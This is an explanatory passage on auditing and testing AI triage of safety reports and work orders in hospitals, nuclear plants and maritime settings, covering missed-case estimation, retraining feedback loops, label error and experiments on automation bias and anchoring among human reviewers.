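An audit can also cover reports that people read and dismissed. In a US antitrust case about chicken, the court ordered a quality-control sample that included 500 documents a human had coded as irrelevant, according to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*. A hospital that sampled only its unread reports would not learn how many serious ones its specialists had dismissed.

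### Other ways to estimate misses

If missed cases tend to lie just below the cut-off, the auditor can save time by reading more reports there. Suppose she takes 200 of her 300 reports from the 1,000 nearest the cut-off and 100 from the other 8,000. If four of the five missed cases are among the nearest 1,000, her chance of finding at least one rises from 16% to 60%. If all five are among the other 8,000, it falls from 16% to 6%.

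She can still estimate the total fairly by weighting what she finds. A serious report from the nearer group represents five, because she read one in five there, but one from the lower group represents 80, so a single find there would change the estimate a lot. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a method called AutoStop, which refines this approach by making each document's chance of selection depend on its rank.

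Missed cases don't always score near the cut-off. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examined a workflow in which no eye doctor checks the software's negative results. Lowering the cut-off recovered some missed cases of diabetic eye disease with little extra reading. It recovered few missed cases of age-related macular degeneration, despite a much larger increase in reading. Several of the missed cases looked atypical, which may be why the software scored them low.

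An organisation can estimate recall even when serious reports are rare by planting reports it knows to be serious. It could insert 50, disguised as ordinary ones, and count how many rank above the cut-off. If 45 do, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. If reviewers don't know which reports are planted, the test also measures how many they recognise as serious. Staff must remove the planted reports before anyone acts on them.

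It is hard to make planted cases resemble the real ones that the software misses. People who write test reports will tend to describe danger clearly, whereas a real missed case may have odd wording or lack a crucial detail. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose testing known relevant items together with variants generated by a stated method. The resulting guarantee covers only the kinds of variation that the tester thought to include.

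Capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals, estimates a total from the overlap between two independent searches. Suppose patient complaints handled by a separate office reveal 20 serious events, and 18 of them are among the 45 the software flagged. If complaints are equally likely for flagged and missed events, the software flagged about 90% of all serious events, and the total is about 45/0.9, or 50. Because complaints revealed only 20 events, the true share flagged could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

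The method's weak point is its assumption that the two sources find cases independently. A dramatic event is more likely both to rank high and to prompt a complaint, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate of missed cases too low. *Using Chao's Estimator* applies a version of the method to document review. Chao's formula compares the number of items that exactly one search found with the number that exactly two found. If these are 12 and 8, the formula estimates that there are at least 12²/(2 × 8) = 9 more items that no search found.

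Screening methods that agree with each other may all have missed the same cases. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of selecting research papers and found that all four had rejected the same 209 records, 18.5% of the total. A later run with another language model selected 13 of those records. The researchers reread those 13 abstracts and judged that two had deserved a full reading.

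A second channel can also reveal events that never became reports because someone silenced an alarm or didn't write up what happened. Even a complete audit of the unreviewed reports would not find those events.

Investigators can also trace later accidents back to earlier reports, as they have done after several disasters. In cancer screening, researchers can do this systematically by checking whether people with a negative result later appear in a cancer registry. But *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven had made this check. The other six counted only the cancers that screening had detected.

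This method assumes that a missed case eventually causes recorded harm. If one missed hazard in 100 led to an accident, an organisation that missed five a year would average one such accident every 20 years. The absence of an accident also doesn't show that a flag was wrong, because staff may have prevented the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a correct warning of dangerously low blood pressure that looks like a false alarm because doctors treated the patient in time.

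### The retraining loop

Missing labels can make the software worse as well as hide its errors. If a database stores unread reports as harmless, a model trained on it will learn from the wrong labels, just as it would from reports that specialists wrongly closed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the same problem in medicine, where a negative label in a hospital's records may mean only that nobody tested the patient. In the example, the next version of the software would rank reports like the five missed cases lower, so staff would be less likely to read them, and those reports would also be recorded as harmless.

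Suppose each new model misses every serious case its predecessor would have missed, plus a tenth of the rest. True recall would fall from 90% to 81% and then to 73%, but recall calculated from the records would remain at 100%. The only visible change would be that the hospital found fewer serious cases each year, down from 45 to about 41 and then 36. Managers might take this as a sign that the hospital had become safer.

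*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulated a loop of this kind with about 31,000 intensive-care records. The models predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. The researchers imagined that doctors could stop treating a patient who was wrongly predicted to die, and that the patient's death would then appear to confirm the prediction. In the main simulations, every wrong prediction of death was recorded as a death. The researchers retrained each model once a year and tested it on the following year's patients.

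The models got worse over the simulated years, even though their performance could look stable when measured against the corrupted records. The cut-off that seemed best at the start had a false-alarm rate of 19%, but after a few years it produced worse models on average than a cut-off with a 9% rate.

Correcting wrong labels worked better than avoiding the same number of errors by moving the cut-off. Adam and colleagues compared a model with a 20% false-alarm rate, where a random half of the errors were corrected, with an uncorrected model with a 10% rate. Both initially added about the same number of wrong labels to the training data, but the corrected model deteriorated considerably less. Moving the cut-off removes only errors close to it, whereas random correction also reaches errors the model made with high confidence. This is a good reason to choose at least some of the audited reports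 at random.

The simulation differs from report triage in several ways. It modelled false alarms, although the researchers state that the results apply equally to missed cases. It also assumed that nobody ever overrules the model, which is unrealistic in intensive care but fairly accurate for reports that no one reads. But people do check the flagged reports, so each new triage model would still learn from dozens of correctly labelled serious cases. Five wrong labels among 10,000 are far fewer than in the simulation, although they make up a tenth of all serious examples. The loop would therefore probably be slower for safety reports and would mostly affect the kinds of event that the software already ranks badly.

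Leaving unread reports out of the training data may not solve the problem. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) construct an example with two kinds of item, both always positive. One kind makes up 90% of the total but falls below the cut-off, so the model learns only from the other 10%. After one round of retraining, the model is as far as possible from the correct setting and gives the hidden kind the lowest possible score. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the loop can occur even when every label is correct.

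Information collected independently of the AI's priorities helps reveal missed cases, but may not be enough. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) models software that sends police to areas where they have already found crime. Patrols find more crime where they go, so the software keeps sending them back, regardless of the true crime rates. Crimes that residents report independently weaken this effect, but don't remove it unless the designers also change how the software uses the data. In a hospital, complaints could play the same role as residents' reports.

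Ranking reports may also affect who keeps submitting them. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an authority that receives more reports about AI risks than it can process. When it ranked reports by priority, the risks it dealt with had roughly three times the average potential damage of those it dealt with when taking reports in order of arrival. The researchers then assumed that groups submit more reports when the authority processes a large share of theirs, and fewer when it doesn't. Experts, whose reports tended to score higher, reported more over time, while the general public reported less. This decline follows from the assumption and isn't evidence of how people behave, but a nurse who never gets a reply might well stop reporting, and an audit of unread reports would miss the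 cases she no longer submits.

Audits can weaken the retraining loop by supplying correct labels for some low-ranked reports. But Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that labels used to improve a model can't also be used to certify it, because the new model may already have learned from the mistakes those labels corrected. The organisation needs a fresh random sample to check the model after each retraining.

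## Tests of automated triage on past reports and work orders

Running software on old safety reports is an inexpensive way to test how well it ranks them. Researchers take an archive in which staff have already labelled each report, for example with a severity grade. They use part of the archive to train a text classifier, a program that learns which words tend to go with which label. The classifier then scores the remaining reports, and the researchers compare its scores with the staff's labels. With a large language model, they can skip most of the training and describe the categories in a prompt, often with a few worked examples.

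Nobody acts on the scores in these tests, so mistakes do no harm. But the tests measure only how well the program agrees with past decisions. Because of selective labels, a serious report that staff wrongly closed usually counts as harmless, so a program that gives it a low score appears to be right. The tests also leave out the reviewer, so they can't show whether a person would catch the program's mistakes.

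### Moving a model to another institution

*Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 7,094 reports that a US radiotherapy department collected between 2012 and 2020. A weekly panel of physicists, doctors and other staff had scored each report from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted those scored 3 or 4 (15.6%) as serious. They trained two kinds of model. The support vector machine is an older method that weighs individual words and ignores their order. BlueBERT is a small language model that had already been trained on medical text.

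The researchers used the ranking measure that Schubert and colleagues applied to ECGs, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. On reports from the same department, the two models scored 0.82 and 0.81. On reports from SAFRON, an International Atomic Energy Agency database covering more than 50 hospitals and other medical facilities worldwide, they scored 0.42 and 0.56. This test had only 115 reports, so neither score is clearly different from guessing. After further training on about 340 SAFRON reports, BlueBERT scored 0.78.

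Some of the drop may be due to a different definition of "serious". SAFRON grades reports from "minor" to "critical", and the researchers counted everything above "minor" as serious, which was 34% of the labelled reports. The international reports were also longer, and BlueBERT processed only the first 150 words or word fragments of each report. This cut off the end of about 12% of the international reports and about 4% of the local ones. Whatever the cause, a hospital that installed the original model would have had a worklist in nearly random order until it labelled a few hundred of its own reports.

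Beidler and colleagues also report the retrained model's results at two cut-offs. If staff read the top 20% of the 115 international reports, they would see 18 of the 39 serious ones, a recall of 46% and a precision of 78%. If they read the top half, recall would rise to 79% and precision would fall to 53%. Eight of the 57 unread reports, or one in seven, would still be serious. The sample is small, so true recall at the second cut-off could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 89%.

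### Prompting a language model

The US maritime near-miss project used prompts instead of training. To test the prompts, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics had maritime experts label 200 reports drawn at random from its 19,161. The main task was to choose each event's causes from a fixed list of 23. A small model, Llama 3.2, given only the list, named at least one of the experts' causes in about half of the reports. The team then merged the causes into 11 groups, added worked examples and extra text from the reports, and switched to a model more than 100 times larger. The match rate rose to between 83% and 94%.

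"At least one match" is a lenient measure. If a report describes both a broken alarm and a skipped procedure, the model is marked correct for naming either one. Merging the categories also made the task easier, so only part of the improvement comes from better models and prompts. The team took its worked examples from the expert-labelled reports and refined the prompts through repeated testing, which tends to inflate the final score.

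The models assigned a cause to all but two of the 19,161 reports, whereas earlier manual work had covered about 2%. This greater coverage doesn't show that the causes are right. The models also identified four kinds of event that could easily have killed someone, such as falls from height and accidents in confined spaces. For triage, recall on these events matters more than the match rate for causes, but the bureau lists checking them against expert judgement as a possible next step.

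Tests should also count ratings that are too urgent separately from those that are not urgent enough. In a 2026 test, an AI agent that triaged readings from remotely monitored patients rated 22.5% of 467 readings too urgent and 8.1%, or about 38, not urgent enough. Rating a reading too urgent is usually the safer error, although it adds to the reviewers' work. But these percentages don't measure recall, the share of real emergencies that the agent rated as emergencies. If 20 of the readings came from emergencies, the 38 underrated readings could include all 20 or none.

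### What nuclear screening decides

When a nuclear plant worker submits a condition report, staff screen it to decide whether the problem involves equipment, whether that equipment can still do its job, and whether the plant needs temporary measures until a permanent repair. They also decide how severe the problem is, which group will be responsible for it and what work should follow.

One of the most important decisions is whether the report describes a "condition adverse to quality", which the plant has a legal duty to correct. A few reports go into a higher category, "significant" conditions adverse to quality. If staff or software wrongly class a condition as not adverse, the plant may investigate it too lightly, and the fault may recur or get worse.

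MIRACLE, the program from Idaho National Laboratory, learns to make this decision from past reports, and a cut-off turns its confidence score into a yes or no. Its developers, Krome and colleagues, advertise it as performing 5% better than other products on the market, but they don't name those products or the measure they used.

The laboratory published a much larger test in *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024). The researchers customised and extended MIRACLE's methods and applied them to 879,485 condition reports from five utilities, which had classed about 18% of the reports as adverse. The best classifier was also one of the simplest, a linear formula that gave each word a weight. It had a recall of 82.7% and a precision of 81.6%. Versions that used language models to represent the text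 did worse, but those models were small or early, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

At this cut-off, the classifier missed 28,048 adverse conditions, about one in 26 of the reports it classed as not adverse. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that a reactor generates about 6,000 condition reports a year. If the classifier missed the same share of all reports, it would miss about 190 adverse conditions per reactor each year. Many would be minor, but the total doesn't show how many would be more serious.

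The researchers also tested classifiers on the significant conditions, which accounted for only 112 of 839,092 reports, or about one in 7,500. The best method flagged 70 reports, of which 34 were significant, and missed the other 78 significant reports. The table compares these results with those for radiotherapy.

| Test | Reports | Share serious | Share flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
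| Radiotherapy, stricter cut-off | 115 | 34% | 20% | 46% | 78% |
| Radiotherapy, looser cut-off | 115 | 34% | 50% | 79% | 53% |
| Nuclear, adverse | 879,485 | 18% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| Nuclear, significant | 839,092 | 0.013% | 0.008% | 30% | 49% |

Overall accuracy in the last test was 99.99%, but recall was low. The classifier missed 78 of the 112 significant cases and raised 36 false alarms. It made 114 errors in total, two more than a program that labelled every case as not significant would have made.

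Looser methods raised thousands of false alarms. One flagged 4,007 reports to find 33 of the significant conditions. Another flagged reports with wording similar to that of known significant ones. In a set with six significant conditions, it found two and raised 7,504 false alarms, because significant and ordinary adverse conditions are often described in similar words.

These figures may overstate the danger somewhat, because a program that fails to classify a report as significant might still flag it as adverse, and a person could then read it and correct the category. The worst outcome is that the program classifies a significant condition as not adverse and nobody reads the report.

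### Choosing which decisions to automate

Utilities had started to automate screening before the laboratory's test. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), guidance that the contractor Nuclearn wrote for EPRI, the power industry's research institute, describes four main uses of software: screening new reports, checking whether equipment failures count under a federal maintenance rule, attaching codes for tracking trends, and sending reports to specialists who decide whether the plant must notify the regulator. In each case, the program handles the reports for which its confidence is high and leaves the others to people.

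The guidance derives the confidence cut-off from costs. Suppose a correct automated decision saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400. At confidence p, the expected saving is 100p and the expected cost is 2,400(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 2,400/2,500, or 96%, so a plant minimising costs would automate every decision above that level.

The confidence cut-off depends heavily on which costs of an error are counted. EPRI says a wrong decision can lead to repeated events or equipment failure, but that estimates usually include only direct costs, such as reclassifying the report. If one error in 1,000 also caused $10 million of damage, the average error would cost another $10,000 and the cut-off would rise to 99.2%. EPRI also warns that the confidence figures are almost always miscalibrated, so a program that reports 96% confidence may be right less than 96% of the time. It therefore recommends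 starting with a very high cut-off and lowering it slowly.

Errors accumulate when a program fills in several fields. If each field is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, three fields are all correct in about 86% of reports, and ten fields are all correct in about 60%.

To keep people involved, EPRI suggests that plants could send certain reports, such as those about safety culture, to staff regardless of score. Plants could also add a check for reports unlike any in the training data. EPRI also expects people to keep screening highly critical reports by hand. But software or staff must first recognise that a report is critical, and Al Rashdan and colleagues' results suggest that software may struggle with this.

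As a long-term check, EPRI recommends sending 5% to 10% of the automated reports through normal screening without telling reviewers which ones they are. An anonymous utility, "Utility G", processed about 20,000 reports a year and let software fully screen about 20% of them, or 4,000. The utility reported 100% accuracy on severity. If 28 of those 4,000 reports were screened wrongly, a 10% sample would have a 5% chance of missing all of them. A 5% sample would have the same chance of missing all the errors if there were 58. A sample with no errors would therefore support a claim of high accuracy, but not of 100% accuracy.

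From autumn 2019 to summer 2021, Utility G's software only made recommendations, and people continued to screen every report. Utility E ran a pilot in 2020, but its test accuracy of about 79% was not high enough for automation.

"Utility D" moved faster. It began with 750 annotated reports and IBM's Watson software, and reported that accuracy on priority rose from 82.8% to 96.9% after more training and feedback. Accuracy on severity reached only 83.1%, but the plant still used the software to replace its screening group's meeting with review by exception. It claimed the cost of screening a report fell from about $112 to $13. The $125,000 annual software fee alone comes to about $14 per report for 9,000 reports, so the claimed cost appears to leave out the time people still spend on review.

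### From reports to work orders

If a condition needs repair, the plant creates a work order, which goes through its own triage. Al Rashdan and colleagues divided the process, from screening to completed repair, into small steps and identified 131 that AI might take over. These include setting a work order's priority, deciding whether the job must wait until the reactor is shut down, and checking whether the work could affect reactivity, heat removal or the containment building. The researchers proposed no AI function for the screening meeting itself, temporary protective measures or formal risk screening.

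This list of possible uses does not show how accurately software would perform them. The researchers chose methods partly from their own experience. In a small test of a related task, a language model was asked to find equipment failures in 100 operator log entries. With the first prompt, it got about a quarter of the entries wrong. An expert noticed that it often overlooked whether a failure was unexpected. Results improved with a revised prompt explaining that equipment deliberately taken out of service had not failed.

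Another candidate for automation is the first step of screening, in which a worker who notices a fault currently checks whether someone has already reported it. Software could do this by searching for similar reports. A mistaken match could stop a new report from being created, which would be a form of suppression. Even a correct match could hide how often a fault recurs, unless the system recorded each new sighting for aggregate review.

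Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that automating all these steps could save at most $14.5 million per reactor each year, including $0.88 million in screening. For most functions, they assumed that software would replace the human work entirely, even where it would only speed up a person's review. They also excluded rare and exceptional cases, which often most need a person's attention.

### Disagreement and error in the labels

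The labels in these tests are less certain than the precise percentages suggest. In an earlier study at the radiotherapy department, staff scored the severity of 59 reports that researchers had edited for clarity. Their agreement was 0.376, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores varied with the rater's profession and involvement in quality meetings.

Beidler and colleagues ran their models on the same 59 reports and used the panel's decisions as the correct answers. Individual staff members' ratings scored 0.81 on the ranking measure, the support vector machine 0.85, and two versions of BlueBERT 0.76 and 0.74. The models were roughly as good as a typical employee at predicting the panel's decision, but this is a modest standard when employees disagree so much. The edited reports were also probably easier to judge than ordinary ones.

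EPRI estimates from anecdotal experience that human error in nuclear screening is 1% to 2% for the most important fields and more than 25% for trend codes. When serious reports are rare, even a 1% error rate can make an accurate program's recall look low. In the example organisation with 50 serious reports out of 10,000, staff who mislabelled 1% of the harmless ones would create about 100 false "serious" labels. A program that identified all 50 truly serious reports and nothing else would then appear to have a recall of only about 33%.

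The opposite mistake, when staff dismissed a serious report, is harder to notice because the test counts a program as correct if it repeats the mistake. New reviewers would find some of these shared errors if they relabelled a sample, ideally knowing what happened later.

Labelling habits also differ between plants. Al Rashdan and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on 4,000 reports, half of them adverse, from each of five utilities. Accuracy ranged from 71.9% at one utility to 88.9% at another. At a utility with data from two periods, it was 85.9% in one and 81.9% in the other. Accuracy was generally higher where similar reports had received the same label. Staff at different plants may use different phrases for the same danger, and a change in procedure can make older labels obsolete.

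### New hazards and short reports

A classifier has no past examples of a new hazard. EPRI warns that most such programs can't detect when a report is unlike their training data, and may give a wrong prediction with high confidence. Ordinary changes, such as renaming a maintenance team or introducing a mobile app that encourages shorter descriptions, could also lead to wrong predictions.

Many tests conceal this weakness because they divide the archive at random. Beidler and colleagues split nine years of local reports this way, so their models were trained and tested on reports from the same period. Testing on the newest reports is more realistic. *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports* did this with the Swedish drug regulator's triage model, which predicted seriousness in later reports nearly as well as humans. That work predates 2025, and newer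 language models may do better. But even a test on later reports includes only the new hazards that arose during the test period.

Short reports cause a different problem, because they may leave out the details that make an event serious. In one radiotherapy report, staff had used the wrong headrest for one treatment session, which left the patient poorly positioned. Beidler and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was serious without knowing which part of the body was being treated and how many sessions the patient would have. In the maritime data, only 14% of reports covered what might have happened if nobody had stopped the event. A better language model can only make a more informed guess about details missing from a report.

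Software that removes poor-quality text may make this worse. One of Al Rashdan and colleagues' checks, which flagged entries without a verb, caught nonsense possibly typed to test the system, but also "Pump oil low", a short but meaningful warning. Another check gave a perfect quality score to an entry containing only the word "cancel" written three times.

Archived reports may also contain more information than a program would have when a report first arrives. At the radiotherapy department, staff could add details to a report as they learned more about the event. A program tested on the final text might use facts that were unknown when someone had to decide how urgently to read the report. EPRI lists such leaks among the causes of failed projects, because a program can perform well in development and then badly in use. To avoid them, researchers need to save each report as it was first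 submitted and test the program on that version.

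## Laboratory experiments on how people review ranked items

Tests on past records leave out the reviewer. In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide in advance which items are serious and when the software will be wrong, so they can count how often people catch its mistakes. However, many participants are students, and the tasks usually involve looking at pictures or gauges instead of reading reports.

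### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

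Ranking makes serious cases rarer at the bottom of a list. In the example of 10,000 reports, serious cases are one-ninth as common among the unreviewed reports an auditor samples as they were in the unsorted pile.

Psychologists distinguish two possible reasons for the extra misses. People may become worse at telling a target from a harmless item, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the demand for more evidence explains most of the effect. When targets were rare, the evidence people required rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from harmless items hardly changed. Professional searchers showed much the same shift as novices.

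Because most suspicions about low-ranked items are wrong, demanding more evidence makes sense if missed cases and false alarms are equally serious. In safety work, however, a missed case is usually far more serious.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect of rarity. In many of them, participants learn after each answer whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants received this feedback. A reviewer who closes a report rarely finds out whether that was the right decision. In one set of experiments on spotting cancerous blood cells, rarity did not significantly change the judgement of novices or experts who received no feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start to count milder examples as targets when clear ones become rare. Small studies also tended to report the largest effects, possibly because journals were less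 likely to publish small studies with weak results.

People are also more likely to miss the rarest kinds of target. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at spotting wrong doses in the top 1,000 reports could therefore still overlook an unusual pump fault among them.

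### Wrong cues and silence

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early experiment on automation bias that used a simple flight simulator. In it, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events needing a response, but it did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it.

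The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always right. The students did not think the aid was infallible, since they estimated on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

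Professionals can make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, after seeing a suggested grade they believed came from AI. The first ten suggested grades were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
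|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The AI was simulated, and after the first ten cases it was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so the figures don't predict error rates in practice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller test in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

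Labelling an item as safe may be riskier than leaving it unlabelled. In Patterson and Kunar's *The message matters* (2024), 152 novices each searched 300 mammograms for cancer, which was present in 10% of them. Participants who saw a message on every image, such as "Cancer Absent", missed more cancers than those who saw messages only on suspect images. A worklist that prints "low priority" beside an item resembles the design that did worse. No group worked without messages, so the experiment can't show whether either design was better than no software.

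*MDEF-AI* proposes the name "AI omission trust" for clinicians' tendency to take the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. It argues that the tendency grows as clinicians trust the software more. This is a theory, but it fits Skitka's results, in which people using a fairly reliable aid were poorly prepared for the rare occasions when it failed to alert them.

### Experiments with newer AI tools

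In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements after other AI models had flagged possible faults. The reviewers accepted 75% of the flags about how a product looked, but only 46% of those flags matched labels that people gave without seeing the flags. Some of the gap could come from real faults that people missed when labelling without the flags, but some probably comes from reviewers deferring to the AI.

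The flags also made reviewers agree more. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than another when the flags were hidden, but marked 59% of scenes when they were visible, close to the 64% that colleagues marked on the same advertisements. Agreement between two people who see the same score is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

Other results are more favourable. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people checking whether court files met legal requirements. The assistant raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time per requirement by over 25%. Precision generally rose, and there was no evidence that recall fell.

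People may also challenge AI more readily than they challenge a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI. But final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI produced more false alarms. The sample contained more cancers than an ordinary screening sample would, which probably kept readers more alert.

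### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which means acting when it gives an alert, from reliance on it, which means not acting when it gives none. In principle, false alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on only 60% of trials. One of these imperfect aids gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but missed no failures. The other missed 32 of 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

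False alarms harmed performance more than misses did. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.91 seconds on average to respond to a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds with the miss-prone aid and 0.82 with no aid. They also tracked the target less well than students with the perfect aid, even while their aid was silent. This suggests that they kept checking the gauge, even though silence always meant that nothing was wrong. Misses weakened only reliance, but false alarms weakened compliance as well.

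Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed. Skitka's students caught 59%, but their aid rarely failed and nobody had told them to expect mainly misses. The comparison is rough because the experiments also differ in other ways. It suggests that people catch misses much more reliably when the misses are frequent and people have been warned about them than when misses are rare, as they are with good triage software.

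In the example of 10,000 reports, most flags are false alarms, while almost all unflagged reports are harmless. Reviewers could easily become slow to act on flags. If they distrusted the software and could see the whole queue, they might check more unflagged reports, as the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment checked the gauge. A filter prevents this by hiding the unflagged reports.

Some experiments are exceptions to this pattern. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored warnings from a system that both missed hazards and gave false alarms, whether the system was more or less reliable. The paper also cites a study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a critical event.

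### Reading order and displayed scores

Seeing a number early can pull people's judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities after reading background information, and saw a number either before or after the reading. Their estimates moved about 51% of the way from the number to the true value when they saw it before reading, and 68% when they saw it afterwards. The paper reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, although its averages and spreads imply about 0.8.

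*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied anchoring among 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later while shown an AI estimate. The AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. An expert who first said 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would tend to finish near 40%.

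Moving halfway towards good advice is often sensible, and the experts were more accurate overall with AI. But wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the AI's influence. This matters because organisations usually introduce triage when reviewers are short of time.

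These experiments changed what people saw beside an item, whereas a worklist also changes which items they see first. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* compared speed with an AI-ranked list and with first-come order, but did not measure accuracy. The low-prevalence experiments suggest two opposite effects of ranking. Serious cases grouped at the top could keep a reviewer alert for a while, since bursts of frequent targets with feedback have helped people find rare ones afterwards. A long run of harmless cases further down could then make the reviewer more reluctant to raise an alarm.

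### Simulated removal of half the X-rays

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence in triaging of chest radiographs*, tested whether radiologists could safely skip images that AI had scored low. They used chest X-rays from 1,964 outpatients, 236 of whom had disease. Readers interpreted the images with and without AI, in random order. They then simulated a worklist in which the lower-scoring half counted as normal and radiologists read the upper half with AI.

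| | Reading everything without AI | Simulated 50% removal |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients found | 195 of 236 (82.6%) | 197 of 236 (83.5%) |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared | 1,498 of 1,728 (86.7%) | 1,562 of 1,728 (90.4%) |

Removing half the images reduced false alarms without reducing the number of diseased patients found. In an exploratory analysis, sensitivity was also unchanged when the simulation removed 70% of the images. This is good evidence that the software's low scores were informative. Readers without AI missed 41 diseased patients, so reading every image is an imperfect standard.

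The true difference in sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 percentage points (about nine of the 236 patients) to a gain of 5.5 points. Readers in the simulation also had AI help with the upper half, which may have made up for cases lost in the lower half.

Simulated removal can't show how readers behave when they know software has sorted the images. In the study, 12% of patients had disease. If a clinic actually removed the lower-ranked half, that share could approach 24% in the remaining images, and readers might then report more findings, both correct and incorrect. If the clinic instead kept the lower-ranked half and marked it as probably normal, readers might skim it.

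Other simulations also did not test how AI triage affects the people reading the cases. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* assumed that the order of cases does not affect how long each takes to read. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* calls for future studies to test how seeing AI output influences readers.

### Testing remedies

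One remedy is to hide the software's opinion until the reviewer has made a first judgement. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 21% of cancers in a "confirm" mode, where the cue came after a first look, and 32% in an "interactive" mode. False alarms did not increase. The two modes were tested in separate experiments, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

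Judging an item before seeing the AI's output doesn't fully protect people from the AI's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a 9.6-point fall among students. In a ranked worklist, hiding the score may not be enough, because an item's position indicates its score. Staff would also need to shuffle the items within each batch.

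The heatmap result suggests that explanations don't reliably expose errors. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on automation transparency, people followed 74.6% of a system's correct advice and 68% of its wrong advice. Explanations that people can check against the original evidence may work better. The court-file assistant gave citations, but the reported results don't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the advice.

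Training on system failures has had mixed results. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka taught one group about people's tendency to follow an aid's wrong instructions and overlook events it doesn't report. On average, that group followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but was no better at noticing events the aid missed. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction reduced either kind of error.

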